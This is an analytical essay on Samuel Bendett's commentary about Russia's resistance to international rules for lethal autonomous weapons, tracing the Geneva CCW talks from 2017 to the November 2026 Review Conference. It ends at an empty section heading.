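# Samuel Bendett on Russia's Stance Toward Regulating Lethal Autonomous Weapons

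## Bendett, his sources and the Geneva talks

Samuel Bendett is an American analyst of Russian military technology. Since 2017 he has commented on why Russia resists international rules for lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone activates them. In his account, Russia accepts, at least officially, that people must keep control of such weapons, but rejects international limits on them as premature. At a public event in June 2020, recorded in CNAS's *Transcript from Russian Advances in Military Automation and AI* (2020), he said that Russia's positions at the United Nations "always highlight the human in the loop". He wrote that Russia considers limits premature in a December 2020 article for an American defense news site, Defense One's *Putin Urges AI Limits* (2020). Defense One's *Did Russia Just Concede a Need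 to Regulate Military AI?* (2019) had earlier summarized the Russian position as opposing limits on development while agreeing to go on talking about regulation.

Russia accepts the general idea of human control but rejects "meaningful human control", a proposed international standard for how much say people must keep over the use of force. Bendett wrote in his December 2020 article that Russia advocates this standard, but later evidence contradicts him. Gerald Mako, a Cambridge researcher, reports in the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) that Russia has repeatedly called any such single standard inappropriate.

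### Posts and method

Bendett is an advisor at CNA, a research organization near Washington, and an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. CNA's profile, *Samuel Bendett*, lists both posts and his native fluency in Russian. NDIA's December 2024 speaker biography, *Samuel Bendett* (2024), also lists him as a non-resident senior associate at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). CNA's profile does not mention that post, so it may have lapsed.

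In *Russian Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research, Development, Test & Evaluation (RDT&E)*, Bendett (2021) described CNA as a federally funded center that serves the US Department of the Navy. He therefore studies Russia from inside the American defense establishment and writes largely for it, but he does not read Russian diplomacy especially harshly. In Defense One's *Russia to the United Nations* (2017), he argued that the position in Russia's first formal statement on LAWS was more nuanced than its strongest language, while other observers treated the statement as plain obstruction.

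Little of Bendett's work is about the treaty talks. Most of the recent press items on his CSIS profile page, *Samuel Bendett*, concern drones, and none of the headlines mentions Geneva. His views on the talks appear mainly in a few articles, interviews and answers to questions, so they are better read as informed commentary than as a full study of Russian arms control policy.

Bendett works from what Russians publish in Russian. CNAS's *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West* (2024), his longest recent treatment of the subject, relies mostly on public statements, announcements and analyses in Russian-language media. Many of these come from what he calls a military-academic ecosystem of serving and retired officers, scientists and researchers who debate future war in print. He also uses the few official documents that bear on the subject. One is a Ministry of Defense program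 for military robotics, launched in 2014 and running to 2025. The program is classified, so his statement that it "no doubt discusses" autonomy is an inference. Another is the ministry's 2022 concept for developing and using weapons with AI, which Russia made public at the United Nations in March 2023.

In the same report, Bendett describes the limits of this method. Russia has released less data since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and its high-technology military programs are classified. The war has also exposed a wide gap between the capabilities Russia announces and those it has, and he expects a similar gap in AI. He finds it difficult even to estimate whether the ministry has used AI-enabled weapons in Ukraine. In *Russian military debates AI development and use*, Bendett (2023) also wrote that Russian institutions probably carry on some of the debates he cites in a more classified setting.

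These limits matter less for Russia's negotiating position, which is public. Diplomats read it aloud and file it as a working paper, so a careful reader of Russian can establish it with some confidence. It is much harder to know what Russian engineers have built and what orders their users receive. In 2023 Bendett described the concept released in March 2022 as the ministry's only official public text alluding to AI across the military, and said that it enshrines human control. But Russia released it in a diplomatic forum, so it is good evidence of what Russia wants other governments to hear and weaker evidence of practice. Bendett recognizes this problem, and closed his December 2020 article with a Russian proverb about judging by deeds rather than words.

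### What counts as an autonomous weapon

States have not agreed on a common definition of LAWS. In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a briefing for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, Creutz (2026) classifies weapons by the operator's role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision to use lethal force. With a human on the loop, the weapon acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, nobody can intervene after activation. Autonomy in this sense does not require AI, since a weapon can follow a fixed sequence of programmed steps.

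The International Committee of the Red Cross uses the broadest definition in common use. It covers any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention, where "select" includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking them. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in the Context of Multinational Disarmament* (2024), from the Russian think tank PIR Center, explains that this definition includes some weapons that armies already have. Mines act on a trigger with no operator present, and some missile defense and sentry systems can detect and engage targets by themselves. So can some loitering munitions, which are expendable drones that wait over an area and then dive into a target. Russia wants the talks to cover only fully autonomous systems, and its definition excludes munitions.

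Other governments have proposed definitions somewhere in between. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin describe the 2019 discussions in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's 2020 yearbook. India suggested defining LAWS by the ability to learn or to redefine a mission independently, which Costa Rica and Peru found too restrictive. Delegations generally agreed to focus on two functions, selecting a target and engaging it. They also agreed that autonomy is a spectrum with no clear line between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons.

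The dispute has lasted because the definition largely determines what a treaty would do. A broad definition would bring weapons now in service under new rules, burdening the armies that own them, while a narrow one might leave the rules with almost nothing to govern. For this reason, many states in 2019 wanted to discuss what the person must do instead of how to describe the machine. PIR Center takes the opposite view, that talks without an agreed subject are bound to stay speculative. The factual record also depends on the definition. According to Creutz, it remains unclear whether a fully autonomous weapon has ever killed anyone, despite reports that a Turkish-made drone hunted fighters in Libya in 2020.

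### From informal meetings to guiding principles

Lethal autonomous weapons first came before an international body in 2013, when Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur, asked the Human Rights Council to call for national moratoria on them. Governments preferred an arms control forum and chose the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that restricts or bans weapons causing unnecessary suffering to combatants or indiscriminate harm to civilians. The CCW's members had already set a precedent by banning lasers designed to blind permanently before they came into use.

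Informal meetings of experts followed in 2014, 2015 and April 2016, with no set outcome. In December 2016 the CCW's Fifth Review Conference, a meeting held about every five years that can set new mandates, created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to hold formal talks. Despite its name, the group is open to any CCW state, observer states, international organizations and campaign groups. Its mandate was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options", wording that Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin call purposefully broad, because after three years states still disagreed about what the problem was.

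The GGE first met for five days in November 2017 and made almost no progress on a definition. Participants told Defense One that the Indian chair, Amandeep Singh Gil, had kept the discussion on AI in general, although many delegations had come ready to discuss definitions. Most of these participants spoke anonymously, and the article includes no reply from Gil. Russia announced at the session that it would accept no ban, moratorium or regulation. Bendett's first comments on the Russian position date from this meeting.

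In 2018 the group drew up ten "possible" guiding principles. In 2019 it dropped the qualifier and added an eleventh, on human–machine interaction, and the CCW's members adopted the full set that November. In substance the principles are these:

- (a) International humanitarian law (IHL), the existing law of armed conflict, applies fully to all weapons, including LAWS.
- (b) Humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine.
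- (c) Human–machine interaction should ensure that the use of these weapons complies with the law. Its form may vary with the weapon and the setting.
- (d) States must ensure accountability, including through a responsible chain of human command and control.
- (e) States must determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances.
- (f) Those who develop or acquire such weapons should consider physical security, hacking, proliferation and the risk that terrorists obtain them.
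- (g) Risk assessment and mitigation belong in design, development, testing and deployment.
- (h) States should consider how the technology might help them comply with the law.
- (i) Policy measures should not treat the technology as if it were human.
- (j) Policy measures should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology.
- (k) The CCW is an appropriate framework for the issue, and seeks a balance between military necessity and humanitarian considerations.

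These principles have no treaty force, and the group affirmed them without prejudice to later discussions. Everyone could accept them partly because principle (c) requires human–machine interaction without fixing how much, which is the hardest question. A government that sees no need for new law can cite (a), (e) and (k) in its support. Delegates contested the wording to the end, and at the insistence of the United States they removed "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from the group's 2019 report, over objections from Brazil and others.

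The GGE later received a wider mandate to prepare a basis for draft rules. In 2024 and 2025, under a Dutch chair, it worked on a "rolling text", an evolving draft with definitions, prohibitions and requirements for human oversight. That mandate ran out in 2026, the year of the Seventh Review Conference.

### The consensus rule

The CCW decides by consensus, so in practice a proposal passes only if no state objects. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, points out that a single state can therefore block an agreement that a majority wants, and that the results tend toward the lowest common denominator.

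At the November 2018 meeting, none of the 88 participating countries objected to continuing the talks. But because decisions required consensus, Russia alone was able to get the formal sessions for 2019 cut from ten days to seven, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Handful of Countries Including the US and Russia Hamper Discussions* (2018), an advocacy group's account. The next chair convened three days of informal sessions, so the group still met for ten days. Russia also blocked the consensus needed to begin negotiating a ban, the Arms Control Association reports, and delegates settled for more expert discussion. The United States, Israel, Australia and South Korea had also indicated that they could not support treaty negotiations, so a change in Russia's position would not by itself have produced a mandate.

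One argument for the consensus rule is that it gives the leading military powers a reason to stay in the talks. A treaty they refused to join would not bind the states most likely to build the weapons. In November 2024 the Russian Foreign Ministry defended the GGE as inclusive and open even to countries outside the CCW, and warned that consultations elsewhere could undermine it. Creutz is more critical of this preference, arguing that confining the issue to the CCW lets great powers hold up what most governments want.

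### New law or existing law

Those governments want different things. African, Latin American and Caribbean states and the Non-Aligned Movement lead support for a treaty that would prohibit all LAWS. Austria, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands are among the leading supporters of a two-tier approach, which would ban weapons that cannot comply with IHL and regulate the rest. Some supporters of the two-tier approach want a treaty or protocol that legally binds the states that join it, while others would accept a political declaration. In September 2025, 42 states called for negotiations on the two-tier approach. China accepts this approach in principle but would support a treaty only when "conditions are mature".

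The United States, Israel and Russia lead the states that see no need for new binding rules. They start from the main duties that IHL already imposes on attackers. Distinction requires them to tell military targets from civilians. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military gain, and precaution requires feasible steps to spare civilians. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires a state to review for itself whether a new weapon is lawful. The Lieber Institute calls those who hold this view "traditionalists". They believe the law binds states and people whatever weapon they use, so greater autonomy leaves no legal gap to fill. Russia and the United States have also argued that autonomous weapons could improve compliance by applying force more precisely.

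Critics concentrate on the weapon review because much of the traditionalist case depends on it. Austria has objected that each state conducts reviews at its own discretion, so the reviews do not set an international standard. An international panel of scientists told the GGE that functions built on machine learning are hard to review. Brazil thought LAWS would dilute accountability. States could answer some of these objections by publishing more about their reviews, as the European Union and the Netherlands have urged. Publication would not address the moral objection, shared by Austria, Brazil and Mexico, that a human being should decide on the use of force.

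Analysts disagree about how far Russia's resistance goes. Creutz holds that Russia opposes regulation of any kind, including non-binding "soft law". Mako, writing before the 2026 Review Conference, expected Russia to accept non-binding recommendations that restate existing law. This disagreement matters in practice because, under the consensus rule, the CCW can produce at most a non-binding text as long as Russia refuses a treaty.

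## Russia's stated arguments and Bendett's explanation of them

### The November 2017 statement

Russia set out its position on LAWS in a statement of November 10, 2017, shortly before the GGE's first session. It argued mainly that nobody had yet built such a weapon. In the extracts published by Defense One, Russia called "the lack of working samples" the main problem in the discussion. It also described LAWS as a wide and complex class of weapons that people understood only roughly, and saw no good reason to ban or restrict them in advance.

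Russia also argued that a definition was difficult and not yet necessary. Together with the lack of working samples, this implied that regulation would have to wait until the weapons existed, because states could not regulate weapons without defining them or properly define weapons that nobody had built. Advocates of a ban want to act before then, as the CCW's members did with blinding lasers.

Russia's other argument in the statement was that work on LAWS could restrict people's freedom to benefit from autonomous technology in general. Military and civilian autonomous systems use the same underlying technologies, and Russia called the difficulty of separating them "an essential obstacle". This argument is stronger against a ban on a technology than against a rule about its use, because a rule on how soldiers may select targets need not affect civilian software. Russian delegates later drew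 a similar distinction in August 2019, when they asked the GGE to discuss weapons rather than technologies, because armies fight with weapons systems.

### Bendett's explanations and Scharre's objection

Bendett gave Defense One two explanations for the statement that month. The first was that Russians did not know exactly how AI-driven military robots would work, because AI on the battlefield was "still an evolving concept". The second was sovereignty, since Russia maintains in many international forums that nations should be free to pursue their own political, military and economic course, and it prefers an order built on that principle to one led by the United States. Bendett was therefore not surprised that it would resist an international body seeking to regulate non-nuclear weapons.

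If Russia resists rules because it does not understand the technology, it should become more flexible as it learns, but not if it objects to outside control of its weapons or simply wants to have them. Bendett's own research gave some grounds for suspecting the last of these motives. He counted at least ten Ministry of Defense research centers looking at autonomy in warfare, and expected Russian military spending on AI to grow.

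Paul Scharre, who then directed the technology program at CNAS, questioned Russia's good faith more directly. Russian defense companies had said they were developing autonomous weapons, so he found it "a bit incongruous" for their government to avoid the subject by saying that no such weapons existed. He also said that Russian commanders had come close to announcing that they intended to develop them. Other participants in the Geneva meeting noted that the arms maker Kalashnikov was already marketing weapons that could target and fire autonomously.

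An advertisement is weak evidence that a weapon works, especially in Russia, where Bendett later found a wide gap between announced and actual capabilities. Russia may therefore have been right that no working samples existed in 2017. But Scharre's objection does not depend on whether Kalashnikov's products worked. If companies were trying to build and sell such weapons, states had something concrete to discuss, and the usual case for a preventive rule applied. The objection weakens Bendett's point about uncertainty less than it weakens Russia's argument, because an army can invest heavily in a technology without knowing how it will behave in combat.

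### The Patrushev speech

In April 2019 Nikolai Patrushev, the secretary of Russia's Security Council, seemed to reverse the Russian position. At an annual security conference in Moscow, he urged governments to agree soon, chiefly through the UN, on "a comprehensive regulatory framework". The framework would prevent the use of new technologies to undermine national and international security. Patrushev warned that AI, genetics and synthetic biological agents could be used to create means of attack often as deadly as weapons of mass destruction.

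Bendett discussed the speech in an article for Defense One. He wrote that since 2017 Russia had agreed with other states that humans must keep control of LAWS, and had agreed to keep discussing how to regulate their use, but had opposed international limits on their development. Patrushev's call for a framework was hard to reconcile with that opposition.

The timing added to Bendett's surprise. In 2018, the Ministry of Defense had announced its general intention to develop military AI, a deputy defense minister had spoken of using AI in information operations and cyberspace, and President Vladimir Putin had called for a focus on AI and robotics in weapons production. Many announcements about AI in particular weapons followed.

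Prominent Russian civilians were also skeptical of regulation. Igor Ashmanov, the president of a technology company, accepted that AI needed a legal framework but thought it was unclear what the framework would regulate. Artem Kiryanov, a member of Russia's Civic Chamber, said existing law already contained the key norms. Both were commenting on European ethics standards for AI, but their comments closely resemble what Russian diplomats were telling the GGE about weapons.

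Bendett drew no firm conclusion. He cited only one other sign of official interest in rules, a 2018 conference that the Ministry of Defense held with the Russian Academy of Sciences, where officials seemed interested in AI standards as part of a ten-part roadmap. Technical standards are very different from arms control, and Bendett advised readers to watch for further official statements. His caution was sensible, since Patrushev spoke of new technologies in general in the passages Bendett quoted, without mentioning LAWS, and the Russian delegation was still opposing new rules in Geneva that November.

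A later speech by Putin suggests how the two positions could fit together. In September 2020 he warned the UN General Assembly that digital technologies could spread uncontrollably and reach radicals and extremists (Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia*, 2021). He wanted states to agree on regulations against such threats, among which he included threats to tradition, law and morality. A government can want rules of this kind and still refuse limits on its own army. Patrushev's speech probably reflects the same policy, although Bendett did not say so in 2019. Bendett returned to the problem in his December 2020 article, which Defense One describes as an attempt to parse two themes in Russian leaders' statements about AI.

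### The 2021 CNA report

Edmonds, Bendett and six others wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia*, so its judgments are not Bendett's alone. CNA produced it for the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center of the US Department of Defense. Its section on LAWS repeats Russia's 2017 arguments about definition and the absence of working weapons. It adds that Russian delegates argued in 2018 and 2019 that IHL already applies fully to LAWS and needs no updating. Russian officials also said that their national legislation could deal with any new weapon that broke Russia's obligations under IHL. They attributed the pressure for further restrictions to "radical states and non-governmental organizations". Edmonds and colleagues took this language as a sign that the debate had split into rival camps, with Russia defending each country's right to build the weapons it chooses.

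The report criticizes Russia much more harshly than Bendett did in 2017. Edmonds and colleagues write that Russia had yet to contribute anything constructive and did not attend the September 2020 session in person or online. They also suggest that Russia, as a late entrant to AI, wanted to avoid legal restrictions on its development work. The report omits Bendett's comment about uncertainty. It repeats his sovereignty explanation but adds no independent support, since its footnote cites the 2017 Defense One article in which he first offered it.

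Edmonds and colleagues were out of date in writing that Russia advocated "meaningful human control" as a possible point of consensus. Bendett made the same mistake in his December 2020 article. Russia had accepted early in the talks that the concept might be useful, but by April 2018 its delegates were voicing doubts, and in 2019 they called such concepts purely subjective and unrelated to law.

### Sovereignty and great-power identity

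Bendett gave the sovereignty explanation in a comment to a journalist and did not present evidence for it. Many other analysts explain Russia's position by its interests, saying that it wants to compete with the United States and China in military AI, satisfy its defense industry and keep its options open. Russia lags behind both rivals, so it might be expected to welcome rules that held them back, but a weaker power may fear that its rivals would cheat or that a treaty would make its disadvantage permanent.

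Constructivist scholars of international relations, who study how a state's idea of itself shapes what it wants, look instead to Russia's identity as a great power. In their view, Russia wants a multipolar world, with several centers of power, and wants the other great powers to treat it as an equal. They read Russian papers and recorded speeches for recurring ideas. This method can show that a policy fits a country's view of itself, but it cannot prove that the view caused the policy.

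Russia's statements at the CCW between 2014 and early 2022 contain many examples. In 2018 Russia warned against any definition that would divide weapons into "good" and "bad" according to the political preferences of a group of states. In March 2019 a delegate said that "meaningful human control" could be used to serve narrow national interests. In September 2021 another delegate argued that each state must decide for itself how to control these weapons, because the state and its citizens bear full responsibility for them.

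Russia has made similar complaints about regulating older weapons. In 2017 its representative dismissed the treaty banning cluster munitions as politicized and said its definitions gave particular states a military advantage. Russia has long experience of cluster munitions, so uncertainty about a new technology cannot explain that objection. The objection is good evidence for Bendett's sovereignty explanation and suggests that uncertainty was at most a secondary reason for Russia's position on LAWS.

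The same record qualifies Bendett's account in two ways. Russia's talk of equality is mainly about its own standing among the great powers, although its diplomats usually present it as a principle for all states. Russia also opposed more than the limits on development that Bendett described in his 2019 summary. It rejected political declarations and codes of conduct, which would not have been legally binding.

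### Russia's definition

Russia had opposed defining lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), but it proposed its own definition in its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General. The submission defines such a system as a "fully autonomous unmanned technical means other than ordnance", intended for combat and support missions "without any involvement of the operator". Edmonds and colleagues had predicted that Russia would resist both limits on LAWS and any definition of them for as long as autonomous systems remained a budget priority.

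The definition excludes munitions, because "ordnance" must refer here to shells, missiles and other things an army expends; the definition would be absurd if the word meant weapons in general. A loitering munition would then fall outside the category even if it chose its own target, while a reusable drone that did the same could fall inside it. The two are much alike for the person under attack, so the exclusion is hard to justify on humanitarian grounds.

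Russia also opposed putting the "highly automated" systems that armies already have into a separate category with its own restrictions or bans. It argued that automation allows these systems to distinguish targets accurately in changing conditions. It objected to defining LAWS by functions alone, although most delegations had come to focus on functions.

The words "without any involvement of the operator" narrow the definition further. Elsewhere in the same submission, Russia said that the control system of LAWS should allow a human operator or a higher-level control system to intervene, including by shutting the weapon down. It also recommended that operators continuously monitor the weapon. Read literally, the definition would exclude a weapon that met these conditions, because its operator would be involved, at least as a supervisor. Russia may have meant only that the operator plays no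 part in carrying out the mission. Without that clarification, a treaty that used the definition could cover very few weapons.

### Existing law and national control

Since 2018 Russia's main argument has become that existing law is sufficient. In its 2024 submission, Russia applied the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution to LAWS. It held that the person who plans an operation decides whether and how to use the weapon, and that the official who assigns the mission and orders the weapon's use is responsible. It did not consider the principles of humanity, the public conscience or human rights enough by themselves to justify a ban. In November 2024 the Russian Federation (2024) repeated to the CCW's members that IHL did not need adapting to LAWS and that Russia was willing to keep discussing them in the GGE.

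Russia relies heavily on the weapon review required by Article 36. It correctly points out that the article does not prescribe how to conduct a review or require a state to publish the result. Russia regards this as useful flexibility, while critics consider it the review's main weakness. Russia would accept only a voluntary exchange of best practices, subject to national security and trade secrets. Other governments therefore cannot check whether Russia conducted a review or what it concluded. Mako notes for the Lieber Institute that Russia says it conducts these reviews under its own national procedures.

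The argument about human control follows the same pattern. Russia accepts the principle but wants each state to choose the form. The Russian Federation explained in 2024 that control need not be direct, and listed other ways to achieve it:

- making the system more reliable and tolerant of faults;
- limiting the types of target, the duration of operation, the area and the scale of use;
- intervening or deactivating the system in time;
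- testing it in real operating conditions;
- allowing only trained people to operate it;
- controlling its production and eventual disposal.

Several of these measures are sensible, and supporters of a treaty also want limits on targets, time and area. But most of the measures are complete before the weapon reaches its target. Mako, drawing partly on Russia's March 2024 working paper to the GGE, explains that in Russia's view a commander can keep oversight through mission planning and the power to abort, without being in the loop for every engagement. Bendett's June 2020 remark about the human in the loop therefore overstates Russia's position if it means that a person must approve each attack. Russia's papers require a responsible human, but that person may have made the last decision well before the weapon fires.

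In a June 2026 paper on military AI, Russia rejected "reliability, explainability and traceability" as concepts for international discussion, calling them subjective and non-legal. Yet the same paper listed greater reliability among Russia's methods of human control. The two passages are consistent only if Russia accepts reliability as an aim that each state pursues for itself but objects to a common standard by which others could judge the result.

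### What survives of the 2017 arguments

Russia has largely dropped the argument that LAWS do not exist. In an April 2018 working paper, it still complained of "speculative discussions divorced from reality" and of the lack of operating LAWS (Russian Federation, 2018). By 2024 it was calling it "common knowledge" that LAWS can outperform human operators. It argued that they reduce errors caused by an operator's mental or physical state or moral, religious and ethical attitudes, and that accurate guidance can lower the risk of accidentally hitting civilians. In June 2026 Russia made a similar claim for military AI in general.

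Russia cannot easily maintain both positions, because nobody can know how well a weapon performs before anyone has built one. The newer position also has other weaknesses. Better guidance can prevent accidental strikes, but it does not protect civilians from an army that aims at them, and Mako argues that Russia's conduct in Ukraine counts against the claim. Russia also will not persuade states that want a person in charge for their moral judgment by treating an operator's moral attitudes as a source of error.

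For years Russia asked for an agreed definition of LAWS, and now that it has one, it wants "artificial intelligence" defined too. In an October 2026 interview with Interfax (*Олег Постников*, 2026), Oleg Postnikov, who heads the Russian Foreign Ministry's department for nonproliferation and arms control, praised the report that the GGE had adopted by consensus that September, partly because it contained the first agreed working definition of LAWS. He also said that states could not discuss further regulation of military AI until they had agreed on terms, including "artificial intelligence", and gave this as a reason for opposing an immediate ban on LAWS. But autonomy does not require AI, so states could ban LAWS without first defining AI.

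Russia still uses the argument about civilian technology. In its June 2026 paper, it listed the distinction between civilian and military AI as a subject for further talks and said that restrictions that impede legitimate innovation are unacceptable. It now also appeals to developing countries by demanding equal access to AI for them.

Russia has not changed its conclusion that new rules are premature. Postnikov saw no convincing grounds for additional restrictions. His deputy Konstantin Vorontsov said on November 16, the day the Review Conference was due to open, that "at the moment" Russia did not share the view that the time for new restrictions had come, according to RT's *МИД России выступил против новых ограничений на автономное оружие* (2026). Nine years of technical progress had removed much of the uncertainty that Bendett mentioned in 2017, but Russia's opposition had not softened.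 This again favors his sovereignty explanation, or plain military interest, over his uncertainty explanation.

Postnikov's remarks also show where the sovereignty explanation needs refining. He accused Western states of promoting the "responsible" use of military AI to preserve their own lead, which is close to the resentment of a US-led order that Bendett described. But Interfax's *Россия не поддерживает немедленный запрет на автономное оружие* (2026) reports that he also said Washington categorically rejects any limits on these weapons and opposes discussing the issue at the UN. Russia and the United States therefore both oppose a binding treaty. Russia is defending its sovereignty against anyone who would set standards for its army, including the many smaller states that want a treaty. Postnikov calls these states radical, as Russian officials did in 2018.

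## How Russia has voted and bargained

In April 2019 Bendett described Russia as willing to keep discussing LAWS but opposed to international limits on their development. Russia has neither walked out of the Geneva talks nor supported treaty negotiations, which is consistent with his description. But it has made the talks shorter and harder to hold, and has resisted moving them elsewhere.

### From 2018 to the 2024 vote

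Russia was already following this pattern when Bendett described it, so later meetings are a better test of his summary. In November 2018 Russia accepted more expert talks but blocked a mandate to negotiate a ban and had the next year's formal sessions shortened. Klare's *Russia Blocks Move on Killer Robots Ban* quotes Stephen Goose of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, who concluded that the CCW was unlikely to make meaningful progress.

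At the Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, states could again agree only to keep talking, this time without a clear objective. *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots* (Kahn, 2021) names the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Israel, along with Russia, as opponents of binding restrictions. The American representative called the result "a dream mandate" because it ruled nothing out. The talks continued after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, with the GGE holding five-day sessions that March and July (United Nations, *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts*, 2022). The clearest exception to Russia's willingness to talk is the September 2020 session, which it did not attend.

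By 2023 some governments were frustrated with the GGE and took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can adopt a resolution over Russia's objection. In December 2024 the Assembly passed a resolution on LAWS with 166 votes in favor. Creutz reports that Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, while China, India, Iran and Israel were among those that abstained. The resolution noted calls for urgent progress toward the two-tier approach but did not limit any country's weapons. Creutz observes that the Assembly's resolutions on LAWS add informal consultations but otherwise mainly refer back to the GGE.

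Russia objected mainly to those consultations. In the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), Russia's delegate explained its vote against the draft that November and said it had also opposed the previous year's resolution. The delegate argued that the sponsors wanted a parallel discussion in New York "under the pretext of ensuring inclusivity", and that this would undermine the GGE. The delegate also complained that the draft used "lethal autonomous weapons systems" and "autonomous weapons systems" inconsistently, and opposed "artificial deadlines" and prejudging the results in Geneva.

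But Russia can block decisions in the GGE, where it offered to discuss only how existing law applies. Bendett's summary should therefore add that Russia has a veto in the forum where it will keep talking.

### The September 2026 expert report

The GGE was by then working under its first three-year mandate. States had asked it to finish preferably before the end of 2025, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The group took until September 4, 2026, to adopt its final report, which it did by consensus, its chair told delegates, according to a United Nations transcript.

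The Washington Post reported that the United States and Russia had weakened the text in about 15 hours of closed overnight talks, each with a team of around ten lawyers. According to the Israeli news site ynet, which summarized the Post's account in September 2026, they secured the removal of three requirements:

- that the weapons operate predictably and reliably;
- that users take ethical considerations into account;
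- that a person approve targets identified by algorithms before an attack.

The document was an expert report, not a draft treaty as Ynet describes it, so the deletions did not release any state from a legal duty. They mattered because the report was the GGE's main contribution to the Review Conference two months later.

All three deletions are in line with what Russia had already argued in its papers about reliability, ethics and human control. Postnikov praised the report in October, after his government had helped to cut it. The deletions also suited Washington, and ynet credits them to both governments.

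### The Review Conference of November 2026

Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that states open negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). On the opening day, November 16, Le Poidevin reported in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) that the United States and Russia looked set to resist binding rules.

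Russia began by blocking the adoption of the agenda in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Farge's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be canceled. Russia may have had a genuine procedural concern, but the dispute is hard to reconcile with its 2024 defense of the GGE as open to all interested parties. It also reduced formal meeting time at a conference that had only five days.

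The most detailed account of the bargaining comes from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Magnus Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that advocates a treaty, and some of what he reports about closed meetings is secondhand. In his account, a clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. The text then changed as follows:

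| Time | Text under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The key passages in square brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to specify and codify existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
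| Friday night | A protocol; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, presumed to be a protocol; then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, around 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

By 2:00 the majority had already given up any assurance of a treaty. Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were dropped. Its head of delegation reportedly said he or she had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Some delegates suspected this was a bargaining tactic.

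Other reports broadly support this account. The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, confirmed without naming them that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate", according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Farge reports that negotiators argued for hours overnight about a few words, and that Russia's opposition weakened the outcome. Løvold is the main source for the claim that Russia alone insisted on the last changes.

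The loss of "protocol" and "prohibitions and restrictions" matters more than the change of verb, which attracted the most attention, because states can elaborate a treaty as well as negotiate one. "Protocol" would have settled the legal form, since the CCW regulates particular weapons through binding protocols, and "prohibitions and restrictions" would have settled part of the content.

### What the mandate commits states to

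The CCW's 128 parties agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on LAWS, by consensus. They did not commit to making it legally binding, banning or restricting any weapon, or adopting anything in 2028. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) describes the result as two years in which countries can suggest rules that may be binding or optional.

A treaty therefore remains possible. Thöni told AFP that the process should establish which weapons IHL forbids and which states can regulate, which is close to the two-tier approach. But that is his interpretation, and Russia had reportedly just objected to the phrase that would have written it into the mandate. Still, the new task goes somewhat further than the GGE's previous one, because states are now supposed to work on an instrument itself, not only a basis for draft rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement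 a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, ABC News reports.

The result closely fits Bendett's 2019 summary, since Russia agreed to more talks but refused to commit to limits. It also made a small concession by accepting a two-year timetable for an instrument of some kind. Russia had opposed artificial deadlines in 2024 and had earlier rejected even non-binding codes of conduct. The concession is slightly more consistent with Mako's expectation that Russia would accept a non-binding text than with Creutz's view that it opposes all regulation. Russia gave up little, however, because it can still block whatever the talks produce.

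### Where Russia and the United States coincide

About 100 countries wanted binding rules, and Farge names the United States, Russia and Israel among the large arms producers that opposed them. The United States and Russia had both resisted a treaty in 2018 and 2021, and in 2019 the United States objected to the phrase "human control". Even if Russia had accepted the 2:00 text, the United States could have blocked it, though there is no public evidence of whether it would have.

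Russia and the United States differ more over methods and non-binding rules. Russia forced the shorter sessions after 2018 and blocked the agenda in 2026. The United States issued a political declaration on responsible military use of AI in 2023, while Russia rejected such declarations. The United States was also not among the three states that voted against the 2024 resolution. In May 2026 Creutz thought it unclear whether the United States had moved closer to Russia's position. The September talks suggest that the two were close on the content of new rules by then.

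This overlap complicates Bendett's sovereignty explanation. Resentment of a U.S.-led order may help explain Russia's language and its suspicion of other governments' motives, but it cannot explain why the United States resists the same treaty. ABC News explains both countries' resistance more simply, saying that they are developing these weapons and want fewer restrictions.

### The February 2025 forecast

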